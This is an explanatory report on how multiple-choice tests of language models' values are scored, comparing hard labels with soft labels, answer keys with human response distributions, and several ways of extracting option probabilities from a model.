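# Hard-label and soft-label scoring in multiple-choice tests of the values of language models

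## How multiple-choice questions are used to measure a model's values

Researchers often use multiple-choice tests to find out which values a large language model's answers favour. Each question (an item) comes with a list of options such as "agree", "disagree" and "don't know". The researcher records the model's answer and compares it with a reference, which is either an answer key that names one option as right or a human response distribution, the shares of people who chose each option. The researcher can record the answer as a hard label, which keeps only the option the model chose, or as a soft label, which keeps the probability the model gave to every option. On an item that divides people, the choice of label can decide whether the model's answers seem to follow public opinion or to leave out a large minority.

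"Values" here loosely means a pattern in the model's answers, which may not carry over to anything else the model does. Surveys of people rely on the assumption that respondents' answers bear some relation to how they act. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, points out that nothing guarantees this for a language model, which may endorse a value when a question raises it and still write text that conflicts with it elsewhere. Multiple-choice questions are popular anyway, largely because the options are easy to count.

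### From text to an answer

A language model works with tokens, chunks of text that may be a word, part of a word or a single character. Its vocabulary of tokens is fixed and typically has 50,000 to 200,000 entries, according to Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*. Given some text, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary as a possible next one. Logits can be positive or negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

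probability of token *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the token's logit, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that is 1 for now. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of only four tokens, whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Their exponentials are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to roughly 19.1. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

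A decoding rule then picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here the first. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so the first would come up about 64 times in 100 and the last about twice. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next one. If the model, input and numerical conditions stay fixed, the logits are the same every time, and any randomness comes from sampling.

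Temperature changes how much the draw can vary. In the toy example a temperature of 0.5 raises the first token's probability to 0.869, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.453. The ranking of the tokens never changes, so the greedy answer is the same at every temperature, whereas a recorded distribution can look confident or hesitant depending on a setting that the researcher picked. (A temperature of exactly 0 would mean dividing by zero; software that offers it usually just switches to greedy or near-greedy decoding.)

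A researcher writes the question and its options into the prompt, the text that the model continues. If the prompt asks for only a letter, the answer is a single token, and the researcher can use the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on as the probabilities of the options. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, did this for a set of moral scenarios with two possible actions each. They asked for "A" or "B", read the logits and summed over the variants of each letter (with or without a leading space, for instance). They ran every scenario with the options in both orders and averaged the results.

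The averaging is there because details that should not matter, such as which option comes first, affect a model's answers. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), who built those scenarios, went further in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They put each scenario in six question forms (three wordings, each with two option orders), sampled several full replies to each form, and used a set of rules to match every reply to an action.

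Another variation is to have the model reason before it answers. Libovický wrote each survey question in two versions, one requesting a number "and nothing else" and the other requesting a step-by-step justification before the number. In the second version, the final number depends on the reasoning the model produced in that run, so the logits at the end of one run no longer show how the answers would be distributed across many runs.

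### Agreed answers, survey questions and dilemmas

Some items have an answer that hardly anyone would dispute. Scherrer and colleagues' test, MoralChoice, has 687 of these, which they call low-ambiguity scenarios. In one, a driver approaches a pedestrian who is crossing the street and can either slow down and wait or accelerate and hit the pedestrian. The team had OpenAI's GPT-4 draft 1,142 such scenarios, removed duplicates, had three annotators judge whether one action was clearly preferable, and dropped the scenarios that a majority of the annotators marked as ambiguous. The agreement is therefore only among a few annotators, and some scenarios are less clear-cut than the one with the pedestrian. In some, at least seven of the 28 models tested strongly preferred the action marked as worse. These scenarios often involved sport or games, such as one in which a basketball player can fake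 a foul, where the line between clever play and cheating is less settled.

Survey questions ask about attitudes. The best-known source of these questions is the World Values Survey. The Center for Political Studies, in *WVS World Values Survey*, describes it as the largest non-commercial study of human beliefs and values across countries and over time. Its seventh wave covered 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*. An eighth wave began in January 2024. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) attributes the survey's popularity for testing models to its complex, abstract subject matter and its multiple-choice format, which makes comparison easy.

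*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) combines 353 questions from the World Values Survey with 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. A typical question asks whether employers should favour their own country's people over immigrants when jobs are scarce, and offers five grades of agreement and a "don't know". The survey has no answer key for this question, only a record of how many people in each country chose each option. Durmus and colleagues caution that the surveys' designers did not have language models in mind, so it is uncertain how far the questions measure the same things in a model as in a person.

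Dilemmas describe a situation that people disagree about and ask what to do, or whether somebody did wrong. MoralChoice also has 680 of these. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. The dilemmas were written or generated so that neither action would be clearly better, and they come without a distribution of human responses. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) pairs more everyday cases with people's verdicts. Both come from a Reddit forum where users describe a personal conflict, such as refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school, and strangers judge whether they behaved acceptably. The final set has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgements, an average of 32 per dilemma. Because the commenters chose to reply, they are a much less representative sample than the respondents to a national survey.

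Russo and colleagues also give each dilemma a consensus level, which is the share of judgements on the more popular side and runs from 0.5 (an even split) to 1.0 (unanimity). Their dilemmas are spread fairly evenly over that range, so a collection of dilemmas can include many items on which nearly everyone agrees. It is therefore safer to sort individual items than whole datasets.

### Where accuracy fits

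Tests of knowledge score a model by accuracy, the share of items on which the chosen option matches the answer key. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that this treats all wrong answers alike. Using 189 models and 31,554 items, they found that a statistical model of the full distribution over options predicted unseen answers better than one that used only whether each answer was right or wrong. They object to the lost information but do not doubt that the key is correct. For a question of fact there is usually no reason to doubt it, because the capital of Australia is the same however many people get it wrong.

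The pedestrian item is close enough to this that accuracy is a sensible measure. A model that prefers to accelerate has made a mistake, and counting such mistakes is useful to a developer.

For survey questions, the usual choice of answer key is the most popular answer. Accuracy then measures agreement with the majority, but only crudely, because an item on which people split 51 to 49 counts as much as one on which they split 99 to 1. The key also depends on which population is surveyed. One item in Durmus and colleagues' collection asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The economy was chosen by 83% of respondents in Russia, compared with 41% in the United States. A key based on the Russian majority would therefore mark as correct an answer that most American respondents did not give.

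Dilemmas pose a deeper problem, according to Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) in *Beyond Verdicts*. They reviewed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compare the model's judgements with some reference standard, while only ten assess whether a verdict falls within the range that reasonable people could accept. They argue that reasonable people disagree on most moral problems above a certain complexity, so a single "ground truth" has to come from aggregating their judgements. Different methods of aggregation give different results, and nothing establishes which method is right. They exempt extreme cases, so the question about the pedestrian could still have a single right answer.

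Someone who thinks that assisted suicide is wrong, and that those who disagree are mistaken, will see nothing odd in an answer key that marks "wrong" as the correct answer. A company may also have practical reasons to want its model's answers to match the majority view among its customers. Both positions are coherent, but each needs a defence that the answer key to a geography quiz does not. Snoswell and colleagues' criticism also applies in part to a human response distribution, because it records what people think but doesn't establish whether a model should give the same answers.

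### How much practice varies

There is no standard way to run these tests. Libovický lists 25 earlier studies that put value questionnaires to language models, nine of them using the World Values Survey, and records how each obtained its answers and by what measure it compared them. Grouped by method, they look like this:

| How the study obtained answers | Studies | Measure of comparison |
|---|---|---|
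| Read the logits | 5 | Wasserstein distance, Kullback-Leibler divergence, Jensen-Shannon distance, Pearson correlation, accuracy (one study each) |
| Greedy decoding | 3 | mean squared difference, normalised L1 distance, none named (one each) |
| One sample | 7 | accuracy (2), normalised mean squared difference (1), none named (4) |
| 100 samples | 4 | Wasserstein distance, mean squared difference, fixation index, none named (one each) |
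| Other, or not specified | 6 | accuracy (2), L1 distance (1), none named (3) |

The Wasserstein, Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon measures compare whole distributions. The mean squared difference, at least as Libovický computes it, compares the model's numerical answers with the human average, and accuracy depends only on the top option. Five of the nine studies with no named measure used the Political Compass or the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which have their own scoring schemes and so don't require comparison with human answers.

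How a study obtains a model's answers does not determine how it scores them. One of the five studies that read the logits had probabilities for all the options but scored by accuracy. Seven studies drew a single sample, which cannot show how a model's answers are spread across the options. For seven studies, including some of the same ones, Libovický could only put a question mark beside the word "sampling". Two papers that both report how closely a model's values match a country's may therefore have measured different things, and Libovický found experimentally that the choice of decoding and measure changes the result.

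### An invented example

Suppose a colleague has been leaving an hour early twice a week to visit his father in hospital and has not told the manager. The manager asks you whether he usually stays until five. You can (A) suggest that she ask him, (B) tell her he has been leaving early, or (C) tell her he stays until five. This item, the human answers and the two models below are made up.

| | A | B | C |
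|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Model X | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Model Y | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Both models choose A under greedy decoding, so both are correct under an answer key that lists the most popular answer. But at a temperature of 1, Model X's logit for A is about 0.02 higher than its logit for B, while Model Y's is about 3.2 higher.

If a study drew one sample from each model, the two answers would match slightly less than half the time, because Model X answers B almost as often as A. Even if the study drew a hundred samples from Model X, B would be more common than A in roughly four out of ten such runs. Model Y would answer A in about 95 of a hundred samples.

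## What a hard label and a soft label are

For a single-choice item with *k* options, a soft label is the model's full option distribution, a vector (*q*₁, …, *q*ₖ) of nonnegative numbers that sum to 1. In the example of the colleague who leaves early, Model X's soft label is (0.48, 0.47, 0.05). A hard label is a one-hot vector of the same length, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 everywhere else. If the researcher derives the hard label from the soft label, the chosen option is the one with the largest entry (the "argmax"), so both models in the example have the hard label (1, 0, 0).

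Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, use the same definitions for a different task, in which language models sort news sentences, online comments and protest reports into categories. They compute each hard label from the soft one without querying the model again, so any difference between the two sets of results comes from the discarded probabilities. Nobody can recover the soft label from the hard one, because with three options, a hard label of A fits any probability of A from just over a third up to 1.

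In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed five models pairs of moral violations, asked which was worse, and checked whether a single ranking could account for the answers. They tested each model on 12 sets of violations. Under the lenient criterion, the ranking must predict the more probable answer for every pair, which a researcher could check from hard labels. GPT-5.2 met this criterion in ten sets and DeepSeek in nine. Under the strict criterion, the predicted answer must have a probability of at least 0.9 for every pair. GPT-5.2 met that in six sets and DeepSeek in none. With hard labels alone, the two models would have looked almost equally consistent.

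### When the two routes to a hard label disagree

A researcher can also take the hard label from a single answer the model writes. This often gives the same label as the argmax, but not always.

Sampling is one reason a model's written answer can differ from its most probable one. Model X will often write B even though A is its most probable answer. *MORABLES* (2025), a multiple-choice test based on fables, compares the accuracy of written answers with that of the most probable answers in three runs on 100 items. It uses a temperature of 1 because at 0 the generated token and the most probable token are the same.

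They are the same only if the model's first token is its answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this can fail. The model may begin with a token that is not an option, as in "I believe the answer is A". Or it may begin with a letter that is not being used as an option label, as in "A possible answer could be C", where the first token would be read as A although the sentence gives C. The argmax can hide the first problem. In *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2025), for example, the chosen answer is the most probable of the option letters, even if another token is more probable. The rule can therefore yield a choice that the model would hardly ever write down.

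*My Answer is C* (2024) reports that the first-token choice of Llama2-7b-Chat, a small model from 2023, differed from its written answer on 51.4% of the questions in a test of general knowledge. Its accuracy was 41.0% by the written answers and 34.9% by the first tokens. When the prompt gave "Answer: C" as an example of the required format, the written answers varied more than the first-token choices, which were C about 85% of the time. A stricter instruction about the format reduced that share to 32%. Newer models may well follow such instructions better, so these figures are not an estimate of today's error, but they are a reason to check for it.

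As a check, researchers can collect hard labels from both the first token and the written answer on a sample of items and report how often they match. When they differ, the written answer is the better measure of the model's choice, because it is what a user would see. A mismatch also casts doubt on the soft label if that label comes from the same first token.

### Ties and invalid answers

Two options tie for the largest probability more often than one might expect. A model that writes out its own probabilities may give two options 0.4 each, and computers often store logits at low precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so Model X's two leading logits, which differ by about 0.02, could round to the same number. When there is a tie, many software functions for finding a maximum return the first option in the list, which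 favours option A. Shen, Zong and colleagues (2026) avoid this in their benchmark MMDM (Massive Multitask Decision Making) by counting an answer as correct only if the right option has strictly more probability than every other, so a tie always counts as an error. A milder rule splits the credit between the tied options, which on average gives the same result as tossing a coin.

Annotators can also split evenly, which leaves no majority answer to use as the key. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition whose organisers assigned the hard label at random in such cases. In one of its datasets, three Muslim immigrants to Britain and three other people checked tweets about immigration and Brexit for hate speech. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants found hate speech and the others did not. For those tweets, random assignment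 decided which group's judgement became the hard label.

*Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) reports that when two emotions tied among the listeners to a recording, a classifier could come closer to the listeners' distribution by giving probability to both, yet lose accuracy, because only the emotion chosen by the tie-break counted as correct. It seems best to leave tied items out of an accuracy score, or to accept either option.

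An invalid answer, such as a refusal, matches no option. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) uses a second model, GPT-4o, to decide which option, if any, an irregular reply selects, and then computes each option's share of the valid replies. Researchers who read token probabilities also exclude invalid answers when they rescale the probabilities of the letters to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives 0.30 to "A", 0.10 to "B" and 0.60 to words that open a refusal. After rescaling, its soft label is (0.75, 0.25), which describes only the 40% of cases in which it would answer. The results should therefore report the 0.60 alongside the soft label.

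The rule for handling failed requests should be the same for both kinds of score, or at least be stated explicitly. In MMDM, a failed request lowers a model's accuracy because it counts as a wrong answer, but it doesn't affect the soft-label error, which is averaged over valid responses only.

### The model's answer and the reference

The reference can also be hard or soft, independently of the model's answer. In one of the Brexit tweets, the writer calls the arrival of refugees an invasion of soldiers. Four of the six annotators labelled it "no hate speech" and two labelled it "hate speech". A soft reference records this split as (0.67, 0.33), while a hard reference keeps only the majority label, "no hate speech", as the answer key.

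This gives four pairings. In the colleague example, the human response distribution is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), so the answer key based on the most popular answer is A.

| Model's answer | Reference | Question | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Answer key | Does the model choose the option in the key? | Yes | Yes |
| Soft | Answer key | How much probability does the model give to the option in the key? | 0.48 | 0.95 |
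| Hard | Human response distribution | What share of people chose the same option as the model? | 50% | 50% |
| Soft | Human response distribution | How much probability would have to move to another option for the model to match people exactly? | 0.07 | 0.45 |

With hard answers, the two models score the same whether the researcher compares them with the answer key or with the human response distribution. With soft answers, Model Y scores about twice as high as Model X against the answer key, but Model X nearly matches the human response distribution while Model Y is far from it. Readers therefore need to know which reference a study used, as well as that it "used soft labels".

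Scoring a soft answer against an answer key rewards certainty about the right option. This makes sense for the driver who can either wait for a pedestrian or accelerate, but it is odd for the colleague's absences, because a model that matched people's answers perfectly would score only 0.50.

Comparing a hard answer with a human response distribution has a different limitation, which is that a perfect match is possible only if people are unanimous. Wang and Li make this comparison for their texts by computing the fraction of annotators who picked the category that the model ranked first. On an item where the most popular option has 50% support, no model can score more than 50%. If the researcher instead measures how far the hard label is from the human response distribution, half of the probability would have to move to make the two match, for both Model X and Model Y.

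### Three kinds of reference

A soft reference can also represent something other than people's answers. Shen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reference in MMDM, a benchmark for general decisions rather than values. Its 5,448 questions cover tasks such as choosing a software tool or working out whether an earlier approval still holds. The definitions are still useful here. Each describes a reference vector with an entry π*ⱼ* for every option *j*.

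For 4,112 of the questions, one option *y* is correct:

π*ⱼ* = 1 if *j* = *y*, and 0 otherwise

For 633, every option in a set *G* is equally valid, as when several tools could each do the job:

π*ⱼ* = 1/|*G*| if *j* is in *G*, and 0 otherwise

Here |*G*| is the number of options in the set. For the remaining 703, the situation leaves the outcome uncertain:

π*ⱼ* = Σ *P*(ω | *x*), summed over all outcomes ω that correspond to option *j*

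*P*(ω | *x*) is the probability of outcome ω given the question *x*. If an online service works 70% of the time, the reference is 0.7 for "the call succeeds" and 0.3 for "the call fails". MMDM uses the term "soft-label" only for these 703 questions.

Many people think that a dilemma can have more than one acceptable answer, but that not every answer is acceptable. A set of valid options can represent this view. For example, somebody might think that you may tell the manager to ask your colleague (A) or tell her the truth (B), but may not lie (C). The reference is then (0.5, 0.5, 0), where the two 0.5s mean only that A and B are equally acceptable. To be correct in MMDM's accuracy score, a model must give every valid option more probability than any invalid one. Model X passes because it gives A and B at least 0.47 each and C only 0.05. Model Y also passes because it gives B 0.04 and C 0.01,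 although it would hardly ever choose B.

The same vector could also describe an event with even chances, or a population that is evenly split. A model that answers (0.9, 0.1, 0) is badly wrong about the event and equally far from the population's answers, but it is entirely correct under the rule for valid sets. The researcher has to state which of these a reference stands for, because the numbers are the same in each case.

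A human response distribution fits the third form if the uncertain outcome is the answer of one respondent drawn at random. The probability of each option is then the share of people who chose it. But this reference describes what a randomly chosen person would say, while the item is about what you would tell the manager. In MMDM, the questions are about the probabilities themselves, whereas a typical value item calls for a choice or an opinion, and the researcher compares the answer with a population's afterwards.

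### Where the terms come from

The vocabulary comes largely from research on annotators, the people who label texts and images used to train and test software. Researchers usually reduced several annotators' judgements to one "gold label" per text or image. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) surveyed the alternatives in *Learning from Disagreement*. They called an evaluation "hard" if it compares a model's output with gold labels, and "soft" if it needs no gold label, for instance because it compares the model's distribution over labels with the annotators'. They also noted a link to distillation, a technique in which a small "student" network learns from all the probabilities that a larger "teacher" network produces, not just its top answer.

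Uma and colleagues left subjective judgements out of their own experiments, although they thought that such cases, like whether a tweet is sexist, were the most serious challenge to the gold label. They used tasks such as naming a word's part of speech or the object in a tiny, blurred photograph. Annotators may disagree about the object even though the photograph shows one particular thing, so a soft label doesn't prove that a question has no right answer.

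*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposes the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the different views cannot all hold. Plank also found it striking that most papers proposing new methods for learning from this variation still tested them against hard labels.

A series of competitions called Learning With Disagreements moved away from hard labels over three rounds. The first, in 2021, gave entries both hard and soft scores. The second, in 2023, covered hate speech, misogyny and other abuse. Leonardelli and colleagues report that it ranked entries by a soft score, because the organisers could not assume that a true answer existed, and gave a hard score only as extra information. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third, which dropped the hard comparison with a majority label. Entrants could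 predict either the distribution of judgements or each annotator's judgement. Predicting each annotator's judgement requires information that a soft label lacks, since (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) gives the share of annotators who chose each answer but not who chose which.

### Other meanings of the same words

In research on annotation, "hard label" often means the label chosen by the majority of annotators. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) uses the term for a one-hot label made by combining several annotators' judgements. In this report's terms, that label is an answer key and doesn't indicate how the researcher recorded the model's answer. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) adds "disaggregated" hard labels, one for each annotator.

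Training on soft labels is separate from scoring with them. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained classifiers on either the annotators' full distribution or the majority label alone. Both kinds of classifier give a probability for every category, so both can be scored with hard or soft labels. Training on the full distribution brought the classifiers' predictions closer to the annotators' distribution on all three datasets and did not significantly reduce accuracy on any of them. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* combines training on soft labels with scoring on hard labels.

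A "select all that apply" item needs a different kind of soft label, because each option is a separate yes-or-no question and the probabilities of "yes" need not sum to 1. In one dataset from the 2025 competition, annotators could give a text more than one of three labels, so each text's soft label consists of three yes-or-no distributions, one for each label.

A number between 0 and 1 can also represent a degree. In *Can Large Language Models Understand You Better?*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of social media posts with soft labels for their writers' personality traits. A label of 40% extraversion, which implies 60% introversion, represents how strongly the posts lean toward one trait or the other, not the chance that the writer is an extravert or the share of annotators who thought so. The team estimated the labels from three annotators' graded judgements, using a statistical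 method that accounts for differences in the annotators' reliability.

"Soft accuracy" has at least two meanings. In *FarsiMCQGen* (2025), which tests models on Persian multiple-choice questions, it is the average probability that a model gives to the correct option, so it scores a soft answer against an answer key. In *TRUSTGPT*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) asked models to judge kinds of behaviour as "it's okay", "it's good" or "it's wrong" by replying with a single letter, and used no probabilities. Their "hard accuracy" requires the same judgement that human annotators gave. Their "soft accuracy" also accepts "it's okay" where the annotators said "good" or "wrong", because people can reasonably differ over, for example, being angry with one's family for behaving inappropriately. It accepts no other mismatch, but a model that answered "it's okay" to everything would still have a soft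 accuracy of 100%.

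## How the probabilities over the options are obtained

Researchers get probabilities over the options from a language model in four main ways. They can read the probabilities of the option letters, score the full text of each option, ask the question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to write down a probability for each option. These methods can give very different results for the same model and item.

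### Reading the option letters

The most common method needs only one pass through the model. The researcher ends the prompt where the answer should begin, reads the logit *z* of each option letter, and applies the softmax function to those logits alone:

*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ), where the sum runs over the option letters only

The rescaling described earlier divides each letter's probability by the letters' total, so the soft label doesn't show how much probability the model gave to refusals and other text. If "A" has a probability of 0.012, "B" 0.006 and "C" 0.002, the soft label is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), even though the letters total only 2% of the probability.

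*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B gives its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995 on a set of maths problems. If a model did the same on a survey question and that token was not an option letter, the option letters would have a combined probability of at most 0.005.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, call this total the option mass. They measured it for a prompt that quoted a reading question with options A to D, then asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly and permitted only the answers 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Several models started by answering the reading question instead. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the five numbers had a median option mass of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. The rescaled probabilities still produced a forecast for every question, but across three Qwen3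 models these forecasts were no better than chance.

The team then supplied the opening words of the model's reply, "Out of 100 such readers, about". *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* proposes this technique, called prefilling, for ordinary multiple-choice tests. Prefilling raised the median option mass above one half on all nine models tested, and the Qwen3 forecasts became better than chance at ranking. But they were still slightly less accurate than a constant forecast of 50%, so a high option mass doesn't guarantee good probabilities. Probabilities can also be useful when the option mass is low. In another of the team's experiments, "True" and "False" had a median total probability below one ten-millionth, but their relative probabilities still separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones quite well.

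The options also need different first tokens. For one of the models, Phi-3, all five numbers began with the same token in the original prompt, so the first token could not distinguish them. "Strongly agree" and "Strongly disagree" would have the same problem if a researcher read the first token of the words rather than a letter.

This method requires the probabilities of possible next tokens. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give all of them. Commercial services usually give only the top few, and OpenAI's returns 20, according to *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025). If an option is missing from the list, the researcher knows only that its probability is no higher than that of the 20th token.

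### First tokens and written answers

*My Answer is C* compared first-token choices with written answers on 414 opinion questions from Pew surveys, using six models and ten random option orders for each question. The team trained a classifier to identify the option chosen in each written answer. The first-token choice differed from the written answer 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% of the time for the largest. Refusals caused part of the gap. The smallest model refused every question on one set of moral scenarios, although its letter probabilities still yielded an answer to each.

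A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers also changed less than first-token choices when the prompt was altered, except where the answers and choices already agreed.

Newer models can do much better. Guo and colleagues had three Qwen3 models answer 240 reading questions with a letter. The most probable letter matched the written answer whenever the written answer contained a recognisable choice. The same models can still go wrong when the format is less straightforward, as with the study's forecasting prompt.

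Even when a letter or number is exactly what a model would write in a survey, it can be a poor guide to what the model would write in prose, and better formatting can't fix this. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) described government actions that restrict a right and asked models to rate them from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). It also asked for a paragraph of opinion, which GPT-4.1 rated on the same scale. The two kinds of answer were close for Qwen 2.5 and far apart for Llama 3.3. In a small comparison with four people on 20 scenarios, no model's numerical ratings differed significantly from the human ones, but the ratings of the paragraphs did for nine of the eleven models.

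### Scoring the full text of each option

Instead of a letter, the researcher can score the whole answer. If option *i* consists of *m* tokens, its likelihood *L*ᵢ is the product of their probabilities, each computed with the prompt and the option's earlier tokens in place. Dividing each likelihood by the sum over the options gives a distribution:

*q*ᵢ = *L*ᵢ / Σⱼ *L*ⱼ

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, obtained probabilities for three possible verdicts on personal conflicts from Reddit. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes an earlier project that scored answers to World Values Survey questions, such as "very important" for a question about family, and averaged the resulting distributions over paraphrases of each question.

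Longer options tend to have lower likelihoods simply because they multiply more numbers below 1. One remedy is to use perplexity, which is *L*ᵢ raised to the power −1/*m*. Its inverse is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, use this version:

*q*ᵢ = (1/perplexityᵢ) / Σⱼ (1/perplexityⱼ)

The length correction can change the result considerably. Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.9 and "B" 0.1, and the options read "A. Strongly agree" and "B. Strongly disagree", each five tokens long. After the letter, the model only has to copy the rest of the option from the prompt, so the other four tokens have probabilities close to 1. The likelihoods stay at about 0.9 and 0.1, but their fifth roots are 0.98 and 0.63. Rescaling these gives the distribution (0.61, 0.39), which no longer describes how often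 the model would give each answer.

Correcting for length can change the top answer when the options differ in length. A three-token option with a likelihood of 0.5 has a geometric mean probability of 0.79 per token, while a six-token option with a likelihood of 0.4 has a geometric mean of 0.86. After the correction, the longer option ranks first, although the model is less likely to write it.

Full-text scores can also favour one option on nearly every item for reasons unrelated to the question. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) attributes this to the model's output layer and recommends checking how often each label scores highest before concluding that a model lacks an ability. Where one label dominates, a small correction fitted on unlabelled examples may recover the differences it hides. This check is harder to interpret in a value test, because a model that answers "agree" to everything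 might really tend to agree.

This method requires the most access to the model. The researcher needs the probabilities of specific tokens they choose, including ones the model would never produce, and a list of the 20 most probable next tokens is rarely enough. In practice, the method mostly requires an open-weight model.

### Counting repeated answers

If all a researcher can get is text, they can ask the same question *N* times at a temperature above 0. When *n*ᵢ of the replies choose option *i*, the estimate is:

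*q*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ / *N*

Sampling works with any model and captures whatever a user would see, including preambles and refusals, but the estimates have sampling error. For an option with true probability *q*, the standard error from *N* samples (roughly, the typical distance between the estimate and *q*) is √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*N*). When *q* is 0.5, this is about 0.16 with 10 samples, so an even split can easily appear as 70 to 30. With 100 samples, it falls to 0.05.

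Low temperatures add a distortion that more samples don't remove. If two options have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.7 raises each to the power 1/0.7 and rescales them, which reduces the smaller one to about 0.04. The chance that five samples all miss it is then 0.96⁵, or about 81%, as Shen, Singh and colleagues point out. At a temperature of 1, it would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. One of the methods in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) uses five samples at a temperature of 0.7.

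Small samples also make a model look more decided than it is. Entropy, −Σ *q*ᵢ log₂ *q*ᵢ, measures how spread out a distribution is and equals 1 bit for an even split between two options. For such a split, entropy calculated from the observed shares averages 0.83 bits with five samples, 0.92 with ten and 0.99 with a hundred. These estimates are too low because chance makes an even split look uneven and rare options often don't turn up. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026), which uses 16 samples, acknowledges the bias and treats the estimates as good enough for comparing trends. Such estimates are less suitable for comparing a model's entropy with that of a survey of a thousand people.

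Some replies choose no option, and Shen, Singh and colleagues divide each of these equally among the options. Suppose a model answers A four times out of ten on a four-option item and refuses six times. Under their rule, A gets a probability of 0.55 and the other options get 0.15 each. If the researcher drops the refusals instead, A gets 1. A model that always refuses would get a uniform distribution under the first rule, as if it were undecided, and no distribution under the second.

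### Asking the model for probabilities

The researcher can also ask the model to write out a percentage for each option. If the stated numbers are *s*ᵢ, the distribution is:

*q*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ / Σⱼ *s*ⱼ

The researcher can ask the model to state a percentage for each option, then divide each number by their total. The division matters only when the numbers don't add up to 100%. Wang and Li obtained their soft labels this way from GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B. One reply gives a complete distribution, including unlikely options, and the researcher needs only text output. The stated numbers can vary from one reply to the next, so *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* averages three replies and discards invalid ones.

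The main weakness is that the stated percentages may not match the model's choices. On the question about the colleague who leaves early, a model could state 50%, 40% and 10% and still choose A every time someone asks it to pick. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared stated percentages with the probabilities of the answer letters on World Values Survey questions. Without any instruction to imitate a particular group, the option with the highest stated percentage also had the most probable letter on 68.1% of questions for Qwen2.5-72B, 61.1% for Llama-3.1-70B and 56.2% for OLMo-3.1-32B. A researcher who reduced both kinds of soft label to hard labels would therefore often get different answers from the same model.

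The wording of the request also determines what the probabilities describe. A model asked "How likely are you to choose each option?" has to predict its own behaviour, while a model asked "What percentage of people would choose each option?" has to estimate public opinion. A model could answer the second question perfectly and still take the same side of the issue in every conversation.

### How stable the methods are

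Shen, Singh and colleagues tested letter probabilities, inverse perplexity and repeated sampling on the same 206 questions from the World Values Survey. They used ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, including several from the Llama and Qwen families. They also used some text-completion models without instruction tuning. For sampling, they drew ten replies at a temperature of 1.

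They varied the form of the questions in ways that should not affect the answer. They used three prompts: a plain one, one that prefilled "Certainly! I would select option", and one that first gave a worked example about which animal lives in water. They also reversed the order of the labels, so that "Very important" went with D instead of A, and replaced the letters with the numbers 0 to 3. They measured the effect with the mismatch rate (the share of questions on which the top option changed) and the Jensen-Shannon distance between the whole distributions.

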